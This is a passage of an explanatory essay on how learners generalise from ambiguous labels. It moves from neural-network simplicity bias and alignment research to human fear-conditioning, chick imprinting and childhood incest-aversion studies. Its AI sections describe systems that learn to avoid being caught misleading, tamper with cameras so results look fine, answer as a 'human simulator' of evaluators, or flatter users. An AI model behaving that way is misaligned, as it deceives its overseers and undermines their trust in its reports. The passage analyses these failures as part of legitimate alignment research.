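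Half of the random draws produce a neuron that fits the learner's experience, meaning it gives no alarm when no feature is present and raises the alarm when all three are. Among these, the shape-tracker, the nearness-tracker and the danger-tracker each have a share of 1/24. Coin tosses would give each of them 1/64, so the neuron is biased toward these simple evaluators, but equally toward all three. The most common evaluator, with a quarter of the draws that fit, raises the alarm whenever any feature is present.

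The tie breaks if one input is stronger than the others. If the shape signal is twice as strong, the shape-tracker's share rises to 1/8 and the danger-tracker's falls to 1/48, so the shape-tracker becomes six times as likely as the danger-tracker, even though the labels and concepts are unchanged. Signal strength plays much the same role here as the choice of language does in the bit-counting example.

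The vast majority of functions a larger network can represent are complicated, so a learner that chose evenly among those that fit would nearly always choose a complicated one. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that classify strings of yes/no inputs. They found that the networks' bias toward simple functions is strong enough to offset the greater number of complicated ones. In their analysis, networks generalize well because of this bias together with structure in the data, so the bias alone isn't enough. There is also evidence from two 2019 studies, cited by Harris and colleagues, that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training.

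This is good evidence that networks have a simplicity bias, but it does little to predict which of two fairly simple concepts a network will learn. Danger may be no harder to learn than shape when both are given directly as inputs, but much harder when the network has to infer danger from pixels. Trained image classifiers often rely on whichever cue is easier to extract, and that cue need not be the one people meant.

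### Alignment by default

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that prior learning might make the intended concept the easy one to learn. He starts with an imaginary model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Likewise, a molecule-by-molecule model of a forest contains trees, but not in a form anyone could pick out. In real neural networks trained only to predict, however, researchers can often find a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

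Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a tree that still matters far away from it. A predictor with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so that summary will tend to be useful to it. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

Next, developers use data about what people want to train a system that has access to such a predictor. The data is only a proxy, since what raters approve of differs from what is good. The labels fit human values, but they also fit the procedure that produced them, including the raters' habits and blind spots. Wentworth hopes that the system will use the existing representation of human values because that is the easiest way to score well, and that the data will be too noisy for the system to learn that modelling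 the raters would score slightly better.

Invented figures show how a few labels can outweigh an advantage in simplicity. Suppose that after pretraining it takes 20 bits to specify "human values" and 30 bits to specify "whatever these raters would approve". Human values start 1,024 to 1 ahead. When the two concepts disagree, the label comes from the raters, so it nearly always favours the concept of what they approve. With the 5% error rate used earlier, two such labels cut the lead to less than 3 to 1, and a third puts the raters' approval ahead by nearly 7 to 1. In the spider example, the labels were correct where the concepts disagreed, so they favoured the intended concept, whereas here they favour the unintended one.

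The system also needs some diverging labels, because otherwise it might learn an even simpler concept, such as politeness. If politeness takes 12 bits, at least two labels must separate it from human values. The data therefore has to rule out politeness without revealing the raters' habits. Wentworth calls this range of data quality a window and concedes that it may not exist.

He therefore gives a 10–20% chance that training makes the system use the predictor's representation of human values, assuming the predictor has a simple one, and about a 10% chance that the whole path works. He expects developers to try various objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, which he thinks would probably select systems that merely look right. If the path did work, though, the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and people could use it to design its successors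 without much fear that small errors would grow with each generation.

Harris and colleagues discuss an experiment that lends some support to the idea that earlier learning changes which concept is easy to learn. Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models corrected some of the weak models' errors but copied others. They corrected more after extra training on unlabelled data related to the task. Harris and colleagues say that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is a failure that persists because "agree with the user" is itself a simple rule that earns a lot of reward.

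In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes similarly doubts that the thing we want is usually simpler than nearby things we don't want. His example is an AI that developers punish whenever they catch it misleading someone. The intended concept is "don't be misleading", and its correlate is "don't get caught being misleading". The correlate is longer in English, but an AI doesn't learn English phrases. Both concepts require a model of what the other person believes, and Byrnes is fairly sure the AI would learn the correlate first, because it connects directly to something the AI can observe, the person's annoyance.

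If he is right, the standard ways of keeping a learner simple would not help. Stopping training early, for example, is supposed to capture a simple, correct concept before the learner starts fitting quirks of the data, but here the learner would have the wrong concept from the start. More labels of the same kind would not help either, because the concepts diverge on lies that nobody discovers, and raters can't punish those.

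Byrnes offers no measurements to support his claim, and which of the two concepts is simpler probably depends on what the AI has already learned. A language model that has read millions of discussions of honesty may already have a simple representation of "misleading", as Wentworth's argument would imply. An AI that learned mostly from rewards would be more likely to fit Byrnes's description.

A commenter raised a different objection to the example, arguing that a capable AI would deceive people because deception served its other plans, whether or not it had learned to care about getting caught. Byrnes replied that both can happen, just as a runner may avoid stubbing a toe because of an upcoming marathon or because it hurts.

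### Eliciting latent knowledge

The most thoroughly studied version of this ambiguity concerns an AI that answers questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is happening. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, since that helps it predict the picture, but people who look only at the picture won't know about it.

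The standard example is a diamond on a pedestal in a guarded room. Developers train a second system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They label answers only in situations they understand well, and every label is correct. Two reporters fit these labels perfectly. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents as true. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and shows the camera a film of the room with the diamond still in place, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

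Simplicity could favour either reporter. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video, which could be long, but its length doesn't depend much on how the predictor works. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, and it could become longer as the predictor represents the world less like we do. The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, described this conversion as the core difficulty when announcing *ARC's first technical report*.

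In early 2022 the Center offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Many of the proposals replaced plain simplicity with another preference that was supposed to favour the truth, and the Center answered each with a case in which the preference would fail:

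- Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and choose arbitrarily among stories that fit the video.
- One proposal penalized reporters whose answers jumped when the world changed only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up the false screen a little faster on each attempt until one attempt falls entirely between two camera frames. The direct translator's answer barely changes, while the human simulator's flips from "stolen" to "safe". But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case inserting the word "not" is a tiny internal change with a large effect on the truth.
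- Others penalized reporters for consulting many parts of the predictor, on the theory that the human simulator has to look up what the camera sees. But sometimes fewer parts are enough to determine what a person would believe than to determine what is true.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually would. Several assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, which nobody has shown for a real system. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it described the problem as unsolved in that sense and said that such situations might or might not arise in practice.

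### An impossibility result and its assumptions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It represents an environment as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Training rewards the agent according to a goal U, and a policy is optimal if it earns the highest expected reward. The developers can train only on a limited set S of versions of the environment.

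The central definition is goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the goal U and another goal Ũ if the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every version in S. In the spider example, "raise the alarm at danger" and "raise the alarm at a spider's shape" are ambiguous as long as S contains only empty rooms and venomous spiders in plain view.

The paper's general lemma assumes such an ambiguity. It also assumes that in some version outside S, every policy optimal for Ũ performs very badly under U, though the paper gives no threshold for "very badly". Finally, it assumes that the training method may output any agent that acts optimally throughout S. Under these conditions, the method may output an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations.

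An agent that pursues Ũ competently everywhere also behaves optimally for U throughout S, because the two goals share their optimal policies there. Training may therefore output this agent, which competently does the wrong thing outside S. This proof relies mainly on the assumption that training may output any agent that behaves optimally for U throughout S.

Friedl and colleagues then apply the lemma to honesty. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable, so a referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but wrong. If an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and makes mistakes only outside training, then a training method with no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator would approve, instead of an honest agent. In one of their examples, a system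 is trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if an engineer labels every training example correctly, the labels don't determine whether the system will predict correctness or the engineer's opinion. These differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

A companion theorem covers an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. Every optimal agent is then an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose reward.

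In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim that no training method based on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, but their theorem covers only indifferent methods. They call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If developers knew that the learner always settles on the simplest concept, and that honesty was the simplest, the theorem would not cover their method.

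The theorem also doesn't give probabilities. If the direct translator were 20 bits shorter than the human simulator, a learner that chose by the 2^(−L) prior would produce the simulator about once in a million attempts. If the translator were 20 bits longer, the learner would produce the simulator almost every time. The word "may" covers both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer.

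Other assumptions also limit the result. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, which removes the Alignment Research Center's core difficulty of translating between two ways of seeing the world. Honesty could fail even without that difficulty, which strengthens the warning, but the result doesn't show how much harder translation would make things. Goal-environment ambiguity requires exact agreement on S, so the lemma doesn't apply if the goals recommend different actions in even one version of the environment. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answers don't change the environment except through its reward, which excludes an agent that can influence what its evaluator sees.

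Some methods try to resolve the ambiguity by giving the learner information beyond the labels. Harris and colleagues describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when they use the model. In one test, they rewarded a small language model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to one-digit sums, and each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt then described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a level absent from training, the model accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. The results varied a lot, and three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. Even if the model simulates an evaluator, the method is meant to control which one it simulates. The test doesn't show whether this would work on questions that no human evaluator can check.

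Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes using a small classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when its output is false. This method uses more than behaviour, so it avoids one restriction that Friedl and colleagues place on training. But if people supply the probe's labels, and label only statements they can judge, a pattern that tracks what people believe will fit those labels as well as one that tracks the truth.

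## Experiments on what people fear or seek after a few labelled cases

Theory leaves open which concept a learner will settle on, but psychologists can test this in people. The closest laboratory method is fear conditioning. An experimenter shows a volunteer something neutral, such as a circle on a screen, and follows it with an electric shock. After several pairings, the volunteer reacts to the circle alone. The experimenter then shows new things, usually without shocks, and measures how far the reaction extends to them.

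The shock is an innate signal, each pairing is a label, and the reactions to new things are the extrapolation. Most experiments also include an item that is never followed by a shock, which is a label too. Researchers measure fear by asking people how strongly they expect a shock, by recording the sweat on their palms (skin conductance), or by measuring how hard they blink at a sudden noise, since frightened people blink harder. Bodily measures are noisier than ratings but hard to fake, whereas a volunteer can give a rating by reasoning about the experiment without feeling afraid.

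### Fear that spreads through a category

In *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011) asked whether people can learn to fear a category of objects instead of one particular object. Kesim, Pittig and Wong (2024) describe the usual design in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*. Pictures from one category, such as mammals, are paired with something unpleasant, and pictures from another, such as tools, are not. People then see new mammals and new tools, and they generally respond more fearfully to the new mammals, although nothing unpleasant has followed those particular animals.

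So people generalise from labelled cases to a category, but these experiments give less evidence about which category. If tools are the only safe items, then "mammal", "animal" and "living thing" all fit the labels, and a volunteer who had learned to fear living things would pass the test. Testing volunteers on a goldfish and a houseplant would distinguish the three. Using birds as the safe category, as Kesim and colleagues did, rules out "animal" but not "furry thing".

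People's past experience with familiar categories can also affect how fear spreads. Dunsmoor, White and LaBar (2011), in *Conceptual similarity promotes generalization of higher order fear learning*, taught three groups to associate two cues that were conceptually similar, unrelated or mismatched, depending on the group. They then paired one cue with a shock and measured skin conductance to the other. Fear spread more easily between similar cues, such as a spider and a web. But people have often seen spiders and webs together, so the fear could have spread through that existing association without involving a concept.

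Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, avoided this problem by building categories from scratch. They randomly sorted eight abstract black figures into two categories of four, called A, B, C and D here. Within each category, 51 psychology students learned by trial and error to match A with each of the other three. They then had to match figures in combinations they hadn't been taught, such as B with C, without feedback and get at least 34 of 36 right. Sixteen didn't finish the task within half an hour and left the experiment.

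For the remaining 35 students, a shock followed figure B of the first category on 8 of its 10 appearances and never followed figure B of the second. The students then saw all eight figures once each. They expected a shock more after C and D of the first category than after C and D of the second. They expected it no more after A, which they had learned to match directly with B, than after C and D.

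The spread was only partial, since the gap between the two B figures was much larger than the gap between the rest of the categories. Skin conductance gave weaker evidence. It differed between the two categories as a whole, but the difference between C and D alone fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The students may also have worked out what the experimenters wanted. Before the matching task, the instructions told them that what they learned might be important later. A student could reasonably conclude that the categories had a purpose and rate the figures accordingly. The student would still be extrapolating through an abstract category, but the ratings would be poor evidence of how unwanted dread spreads. The result is equally consistent with Byrnes's model, in which a learned predictor can set off a reaction by itself, and with deliberate reasoning.

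Bennett, Meulders and colleagues (2015), in *Words putting pain in motion*, found a similar spread of fear from words to actions. They taught 80 volunteers artificial categories that each contained a nonsense word and a joystick movement. For 41 volunteers, one word was paired with a painful shock. For the other 39, the same word was paired only with terms such as "danger" and "injury". Everyone then made the movements after being told that a shock might follow, though none did. People reported more fear of the movement in the same category as the threatening word, especially if they had received real shocks. This offers some support for Millidge's claim that language can label cases a person has never experienced, although the measures of fear were mostly people's own reports.

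### What one safe example changes

Vervoort and colleagues also tested what happens when a new label contradicts the learned fear. One group of students saw B, the figure that had been paired with a shock, 15 times without one. They came to expect a shock less from B and from the other members of its category. A second group saw C 15 times without a shock. They stopped expecting a shock from C, but they still expected one from B, and their expectation was still higher for D than for its counterpart in the other category.

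In the spider example, a harmless garden spider ruled out every evaluator that would have raised the alarm at it. But these students behaved more like someone who keeps the general fear and makes an exception for garden spiders. This is discouraging for a teacher who wants to correct an overly broad concept, because each counterexample may fix only the case it covers.

The evidence for this is weak. The second group hadn't expected many shocks from C from the start, so they had little to unlearn, as Vervoort and colleagues acknowledge. Two earlier experiments with artificial categories also gave different results. In one, extinguishing fear of a single figure reduced fear of the others in its category, but that experiment had only eight participants and no statistical tests, and the researchers had paired every figure in the category with a shock beforehand.

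### Typical and unusual examples

People may learn a category better from some of its members than from others. Kesim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dunsmoor and Murphy trained people to fear either typical mammals, such as cows, or unusual ones, such as bats, and then tested them on the other kind. Fear spread further from typical animals to unusual ones than the other way round. Physical resemblance can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions. Dunsmoor and Murphy suggested that a cow makes people think of mammals in general, while people trained on a bat learn only about bats.

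Kesim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in what people do to protect themselves. A loud burst of noise came with mammals but not with birds. They trained 53 students on typical mammals (bears, cows and gorillas) and 55 on unusual ones (bats, platypuses and seals). The students could then lower the chance of a noise by giving up part of a hypothetical sum of money. The students trained on unusual mammals separated new mammals from new birds more sharply, the opposite of what Kesim and colleagues expected.

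One possible reason is that bears, cows and gorillas fit "large land animal" as well as "mammal", and seals and bats are not large land animals. Bats, platypuses and seals have little in common except being mammals, so training on them leaves fewer alternatives. Nobody tested this explanation, and a simpler one is that the students trained on animals like bats had an easier test. They had to judge animals like cows, which are easy to recognize as mammals, while the students trained on animals like cows had to judge animals like platypuses.

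### Similarity gradients and rules

Animals, pictures and words differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell exactly which concept someone learned. Other experiments vary a single feature, such as colour or size, and plot the response against it. Psychologists call this curve a generalization gradient.

Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, trace the method to experiments on pigeons. In 1956 Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for responding to a light of one colour, then tested them with other colours. The birds responded less the further a colour was from the original, and the decline was the same in both directions. The next year Hanson showed that if responses to a nearby colour went unrewarded, the birds responded most to a colour slightly beyond the rewarded one, away from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift.

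People given similar training often behave differently. Suppose a bluish-green patch comes with a shock and a slightly greener one doesn't. These labels fit both "the closer to that bluish green, the worse" and "the bluer, the worse". A person using the first concept would relax on seeing a much bluer patch, while a person using the second would expect a shock even more than from the bluish-green one.

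Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on colours between green and blue, one on causal judgements and one with real shocks, and asked participants which rule they had used. The rules participants reported closely matched their responses. After the same training, some people had a peaked gradient and others had one that kept rising.

The average over everyone showed a peak shift, but Lee and colleagues could separate it into the peaked and rising gradients. The invented ratings below, with equal numbers of people in the two groups, show how averaging the two gradients can produce a peak shift.

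| Colour patch | People who judge by similarity | People who think bluer is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shocked | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| One step bluer | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Two steps bluer | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Three steps bluer | 10 | 100 | 55 |

The average rating is highest one step beyond the shocked patch, but neither group's ratings peak there, so an experimenter who reported only averages would describe a concept that no participant had learned.

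Ahmed and Lovibond had earlier sorted people by their reported rules in the same way, using circles of different sizes in one experiment and a dot at different positions in a box in another. Lee and colleagues point out a weakness in each. A bigger circle may count as a more intense stimulus, and even animals tend to respond more strongly to more intense stimuli. The box has an obvious middle, which may encourage people to think in terms of left, centre and right.

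Size seemed to have a meaning of its own in an experiment by Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*. The 99 people whose ratings they analysed had learned that a shock usually followed a medium-sized circle. When asked afterwards to choose from three descriptions of how they had judged the other circles, 59 chose a linear rule, 33 chose similarity and 7 chose no rule. The people who chose similarity gave their highest ratings to the trained circle, while those who chose the linear rule expected shocks most from larger circles.

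More than half of those who had seen only one circle in training also chose the linear rule, though nothing in their training suggested that larger circles were worse. People who had also learned that the smallest circle was safe expected a shock most from the largest circle, even though no shock had ever followed it. When the largest circle was the safe one, ratings rose with size up to the circle paired with shock and then fell, rather than being highest for the smallest circle. People seem to have already suspected that bigger things are more dangerous, and labels on one or two circles didn't remove that suspicion.

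The match between rules and ratings is limited evidence that the rules guided the ratings. People in this experiment chose their rule after giving their ratings, so some may have picked the description that best fitted those ratings. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which instructions changed the rules people formed, which suggests that conscious reasoning plays a large part in these experiments.

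### When people can't tell the stimuli apart

After one circle has been paired with a shock, a person may fear a new circle because they mistake it for the first, which involves no extrapolation, or because they see that it is different and extrapolate to it. Lovibond, Lee and Hayes (2020) separate these two explanations in *Stimulus Discriminability and Induction as Independent Components of Generalization*.

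People often mistake a new stimulus for the trained one. Zaman, Struyf and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization*, trained 40 people on the middle one of seven circles, pairing it with a shock half the time. On each later trial, people said whether the circle was the trained one and then rated how strongly they expected a shock. They mistook a new circle for the trained one on 32% of trials and recognized the trained one only 56% of the time, not much better than guessing.

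People expected shocks more when they judged a circle to be the trained one. But the curve of their ratings across sizes had much the same shape whether they had answered "same" or "different", so mistaking one circle for another can't be the whole explanation. Asking whether the circles matched also affected the ratings. In a comparison group of 20 who weren't asked, ratings varied less with size, perhaps because they paid less attention to it.

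This objection matters most for experiments that used circles and colours. People can easily tell a cow from a bat, and the students who learned Vervoort and colleagues' abstract figures had to tell those figures apart to pass the matching test.

Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023), in *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, tried to separate these causes person by person. They modelled two experiments with 40 people each, in which volunteers estimated each circle's size as well as rating how strongly they expected a shock. In the model, the strength of the response to a new circle is

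g = v × e^(−λd)

where v is how strongly the person has learned to expect a shock from the trained circle, d is the difference in size between the two circles, and λ is how quickly the response falls off with that difference. The value v grows by the same error-correcting rule as the value function in the hidden spider example.

If λ is 0.05 per millimetre, the response to a circle 15 mm larger or smaller than the trained one is e^(−0.75), or about 47%, of the response to the trained circle. Yu and colleagues call someone an overgeneralizer if λ is below 0.0052, so that even a circle 68.6 mm away, the greatest difference in the experiments, gets at least 70% of that response. The difference d can be the actual or the perceived difference in size. Researchers can therefore use the model to attribute a flat gradient to poor learning, poor perception or a real tendency to generalize widely.

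| Group | Experiment 1: one circle, shock on 50% of its appearances | Experiment 2: a shocked and a safe circle, shock on 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing measurable | 35% | 10% |
| Overgeneralized | 5% | 7.5% |
| Generalized by actual size | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Generalized by perceived size | 12.5% | 45% |
| Model could not classify | 20% | 10% |

Many people who seemed to fear everything had therefore not learned which circle to fear. Very few truly overgeneralized, and 5% of a 40-person experiment is two people.

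The model assigned 95.5% of 200 simulated people to the right group, but every simulated person was generated from one of its four groups. None of those groups represents the rule "bigger is worse". In the second experiment, the circle paired with shock was either the smallest or the largest, so a size rule and a similarity rule would produce gradients that slope the same way. Some people the model placed in a similarity group may therefore have been following a size rule. Yu and colleagues used only the ratings because they had too few startle measurements, so the percentages describe what people expected more than how afraid they were.

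### Anxiety and ambiguous training

When labels fit several concepts, a person's temperament might help determine which one they learn. Psychologists have studied this mainly through trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, measured by questionnaire. Kesim and colleagues cite Wong and Lovibond among the researchers who have linked it to how far fear spreads. The link should be strongest when training is ambiguous, because nearly everybody reacts the same way when one circle clearly means a shock and another clearly doesn't.

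Wong and Beckers trained people on unusual animals, which left it unclear whether the whole category was dangerous. More anxious people then extended their fear to new members of the category further than less anxious people did. Kesim and colleagues set out to extend this study, and found that more anxious students distinguished less between the two categories, mainly because they took more precautions against the safe one. Dunsmoor and colleagues also found that the spread of fear correlated with trait anxiety in their experiment with conceptually similar cues, such as a spider and a web.

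*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports that, among 140 people, the gap between more and less anxious participants widened as stimuli became less like the one paired with a shock. If anxious people were only worse at telling similar stimuli apart, the gap should have been largest for the most similar stimuli. A model in which aversive value passes from one stimulus to another also fitted the more anxious participants relatively better.

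These are correlations, so they don't show that anxiety causes the wider concept. Repeatedly settling on wide concepts of danger could also make a person anxious.

### Rewards on objects with several features

Rewards create the same ambiguity. If a person wins money for choosing a card with a diagonal line and a circle on it, the reward could be for the line, the circle or the combination. Researchers study this by giving people or animals objects that vary in several ways at once, only one of which predicts reward. Attention seems to influence which one they learn about. According to the review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, attention affects how much each feature counts when the learner chooses and how much each feature's value changes after the outcome. Outcomes in turn shift attention.

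*A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* gives a formula for the first of these effects. The value of a card is

V = a × W(line) + (1 − a) × W(shape)

where a is the share of attention on the line and each W is the value learned for that feature. Suppose attention also scales the learning, so that a feature with nine times the attention gains nine times the value from each reward. Two people then see only cards on which the diagonal line and the circle appear together, and every one pays 1. With attention split evenly, both features end up with a value of 1, and a card with only one of them is worth 0.5. With 90% of attention on the line, the line's value settles at about 1.10 and the circle's at about 0.12. A card with the line alone is then worth about 0.99, and one with the circle alone about 0.01.

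Both people value the training cards at exactly 1, so we couldn't tell them apart by their choices during training. Attention counts twice, once in learning and once in choosing, so a 90 to 10 split in attention becomes roughly a 99 to 1 split in value. Signal strength had a similar effect in the artificial neuron, but attention can change from moment to moment, and a teacher can direct it.

Researchers use set-shifting tasks to test whether a learner has grasped which kind of feature matters, and not just one rewarded example. A rat might first learn that one smell leads to food, then face entirely new smells and sights. If it learns quickly when smell still matters and slowly when sight matters instead, it has probably learned something like "attend to smell". Aluisi, Rubinchik and Morris (2018), in *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task*, adapted this design for rats,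 using cues that combined place, smell and sight, and explained the animals' learning by how they allocated attention among the three. This explanation depends partly on their model, since attention can't be observed directly. Other researchers have used rats' head movements to measure attention independently.

Reward may teach people very little if they don't notice the relevant feature. *When Money Is Not Enough* (2014) reports experiments on hand movements in which only one aspect of the movement, such as its direction, affected success. People who knew or noticed which aspect mattered could use the rewards to improve. The others learned much more slowly, and only when further signals, such as how much their results varied, agreed with the reward. The researchers add that they and another laboratory had repeatedly failed to get strong learning from reward alone in complicated movements,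 which they suggest may be why people often need a coach to improve a skill.

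## Natural cases: imprinting in birds and sexual aversion between childhood companions

Volunteers in fear experiments know they are being tested, and many consciously work out a rule. Newly hatched chicks and small children solve a related problem without such awareness when they learn to treat some individuals as family. No inherited circuit can encode what a particular mother or brother looks like, so chicks and children seem to rely on cues that usually accompany a relative. Researchers have learned most from cases where the cue is present without a relative.

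### What a chick takes for its mother

Filial imprinting happens in birds that can walk soon after hatching, such as chickens, ducks and geese. The young bird follows a conspicuous object, learns what it looks like and then directs its social behaviour mainly toward that object. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's finding that incubator-hatched geese attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, which for one brood was Lorenz's boots. Chicks also imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough.

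In a nest, the first large moving thing a chick sees is nearly always its mother, so "mother" and "first large moving thing" usually describe the same object. The boots fit only the second description. Even so, chicks don't imprint equally readily on every object, because they have preferences before they have seen anything.

In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Johan Bolhuis and Mark Johnson showed chicks from a dark incubator either a rotating red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, and later let them choose between the two. Soon after training, the chicks favoured whichever object they had seen. Chicks tested a day later leaned further toward the fowl, including chicks that had seen neither object.

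Horn's group concluded that the arrangement of features on the head attracted the chicks, and that the heads of other birds or even predatory mammals might also attract them. According to *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, their support for this was mostly indirect. For example, chicks showed no preference between a complete stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box, but a noisy test could also produce that result. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes later, more direct evidence. Two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled versions with the same colours and fineness of detail.

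Motion also attracts chicks. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and showed them a few points of light that moved like the torso and limbs of a walking animal. The chicks approached these patterns on first sight, whether the walk was a hen's or a cat's. Untrained chicks also respond to simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that untrained chicks approach things that are red and large, features that distinguish an adult hen's head and body from those of another chick.

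None of these preferences is a concept of a mother, or even of a hen. A cat has the preferred motion and a face, another chick has both but is small, and a red box has only the preferred colour. Together the preferences usually leave one candidate in a nest, and the chick then learns what that individual looks like by imprinting on it. Chicks also imprint more strongly on objects that they would have approached anyway.

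Chicks' preferences seem quite specific. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, tested another plausible sign of a living creature and found no preference for it. Chicks seem to hatch with a few separate detectors that together work well enough in a farmyard. If they hatched with a general concept of "living thing", we might expect any good sign of life to attract them.

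The chick learns more than a fixed image. McCabe's review *Filial Imprinting* (2026) reports that chicks recognize some abstract features of the object they imprinted on and come to prefer something slightly different from it. A hen's appearance changes as she moves, so a chick that accepted only the view it had learned would soon lose her.

Imprinting therefore partly gets around Turner's argument that the genome can't locate a learned concept, because the genome needs to supply only crude detectors and a rule for learning from whatever triggers them. This fits well with the philosopher Carruthers's description, in *Innateness in Mind*, of innate learning systems that experience makes more precise.

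Imprinting fits the idea of a trained evaluator less well, because a gosling can become attached to a pair of boots even if nothing good or bad follows the sight of them. *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* contrasts this learning by exposure with associative learning, such as fear conditioning. The nearest thing to a label is the bird's own attraction, so an experimenter who supplies an attractive substitute in effect supplies a wrong label.

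### Companions who rarely marry

In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish sociologist, proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to one another, whether or not they are related. The aversion would have evolved because children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Children can't observe genes directly, but in ancestral times most of the children they lived with would have been their siblings.

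The kibbutzim, Israel's collective rural communities, looked like a natural test. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children from birth in same-age groups. The children slept, ate and washed together and saw their parents for two to four hours a day. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined the records of 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. He had calculated that about 4% of marriages, or about 111 couples, should fall within small groups, but he found only 14 couples from the same group. None of the 14 had been together throughout their first six years.

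How surprising 14 is depends on that calculation. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) describes Hartung's 1985 reanalysis of the records, which found the number close to what one would expect given the other partners available. Nearly all of these young people served in the army before marrying, and many would have met someone there.

Shepher also concluded that the first six years of life were decisive, a claim that depends entirely on the 14 exceptions. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, 12 of those couples joined the same group only after the age of three, so Shepher's reasoning supports a period of three years about as well as one of six.

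Arthur Wolf, another anthropologist, studied more than 14,000 marriages in northern Taiwan, where families arranged marriages in two ways. In a "major" marriage the couple met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage a family adopted a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would marry. Major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages ended in divorce 2.5 times as often. Minor marriages also produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often the younger the girl had been at adoption, especially if she was under three.

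Custom in Taiwan favoured these marriages, so a taboo against marrying a companion can't easily explain why they did badly. But families often treated adopted girls harshly, and neighbours looked down on minor marriages, which might also explain it. The effect of age at adoption is some evidence against the low status explanation, since every minor marriage had the same low status. It doesn't rule out the ordinary incest taboo, because, as Read pointed out, families raised the pair as brother and sister and told them otherwise only when the marriage was due. A girl adopted at one had spent longer thinking of the boy as her brother than a girl adopted at eight, so we would expect the same pattern from the taboo.

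"Aversion" may also be too strong a word. Shor and Simchai (2009) point out in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average.

### Two cues for a sibling

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) looked at people's feelings about their own siblings, not at marriage records. They surveyed more than 600 people, according to UCSB, Tooby and Cosmides's university. They related each person's childhood to their altruism toward a sibling, their disgust at the thought of sex with that sibling, and their moral disapproval of incest between other people.

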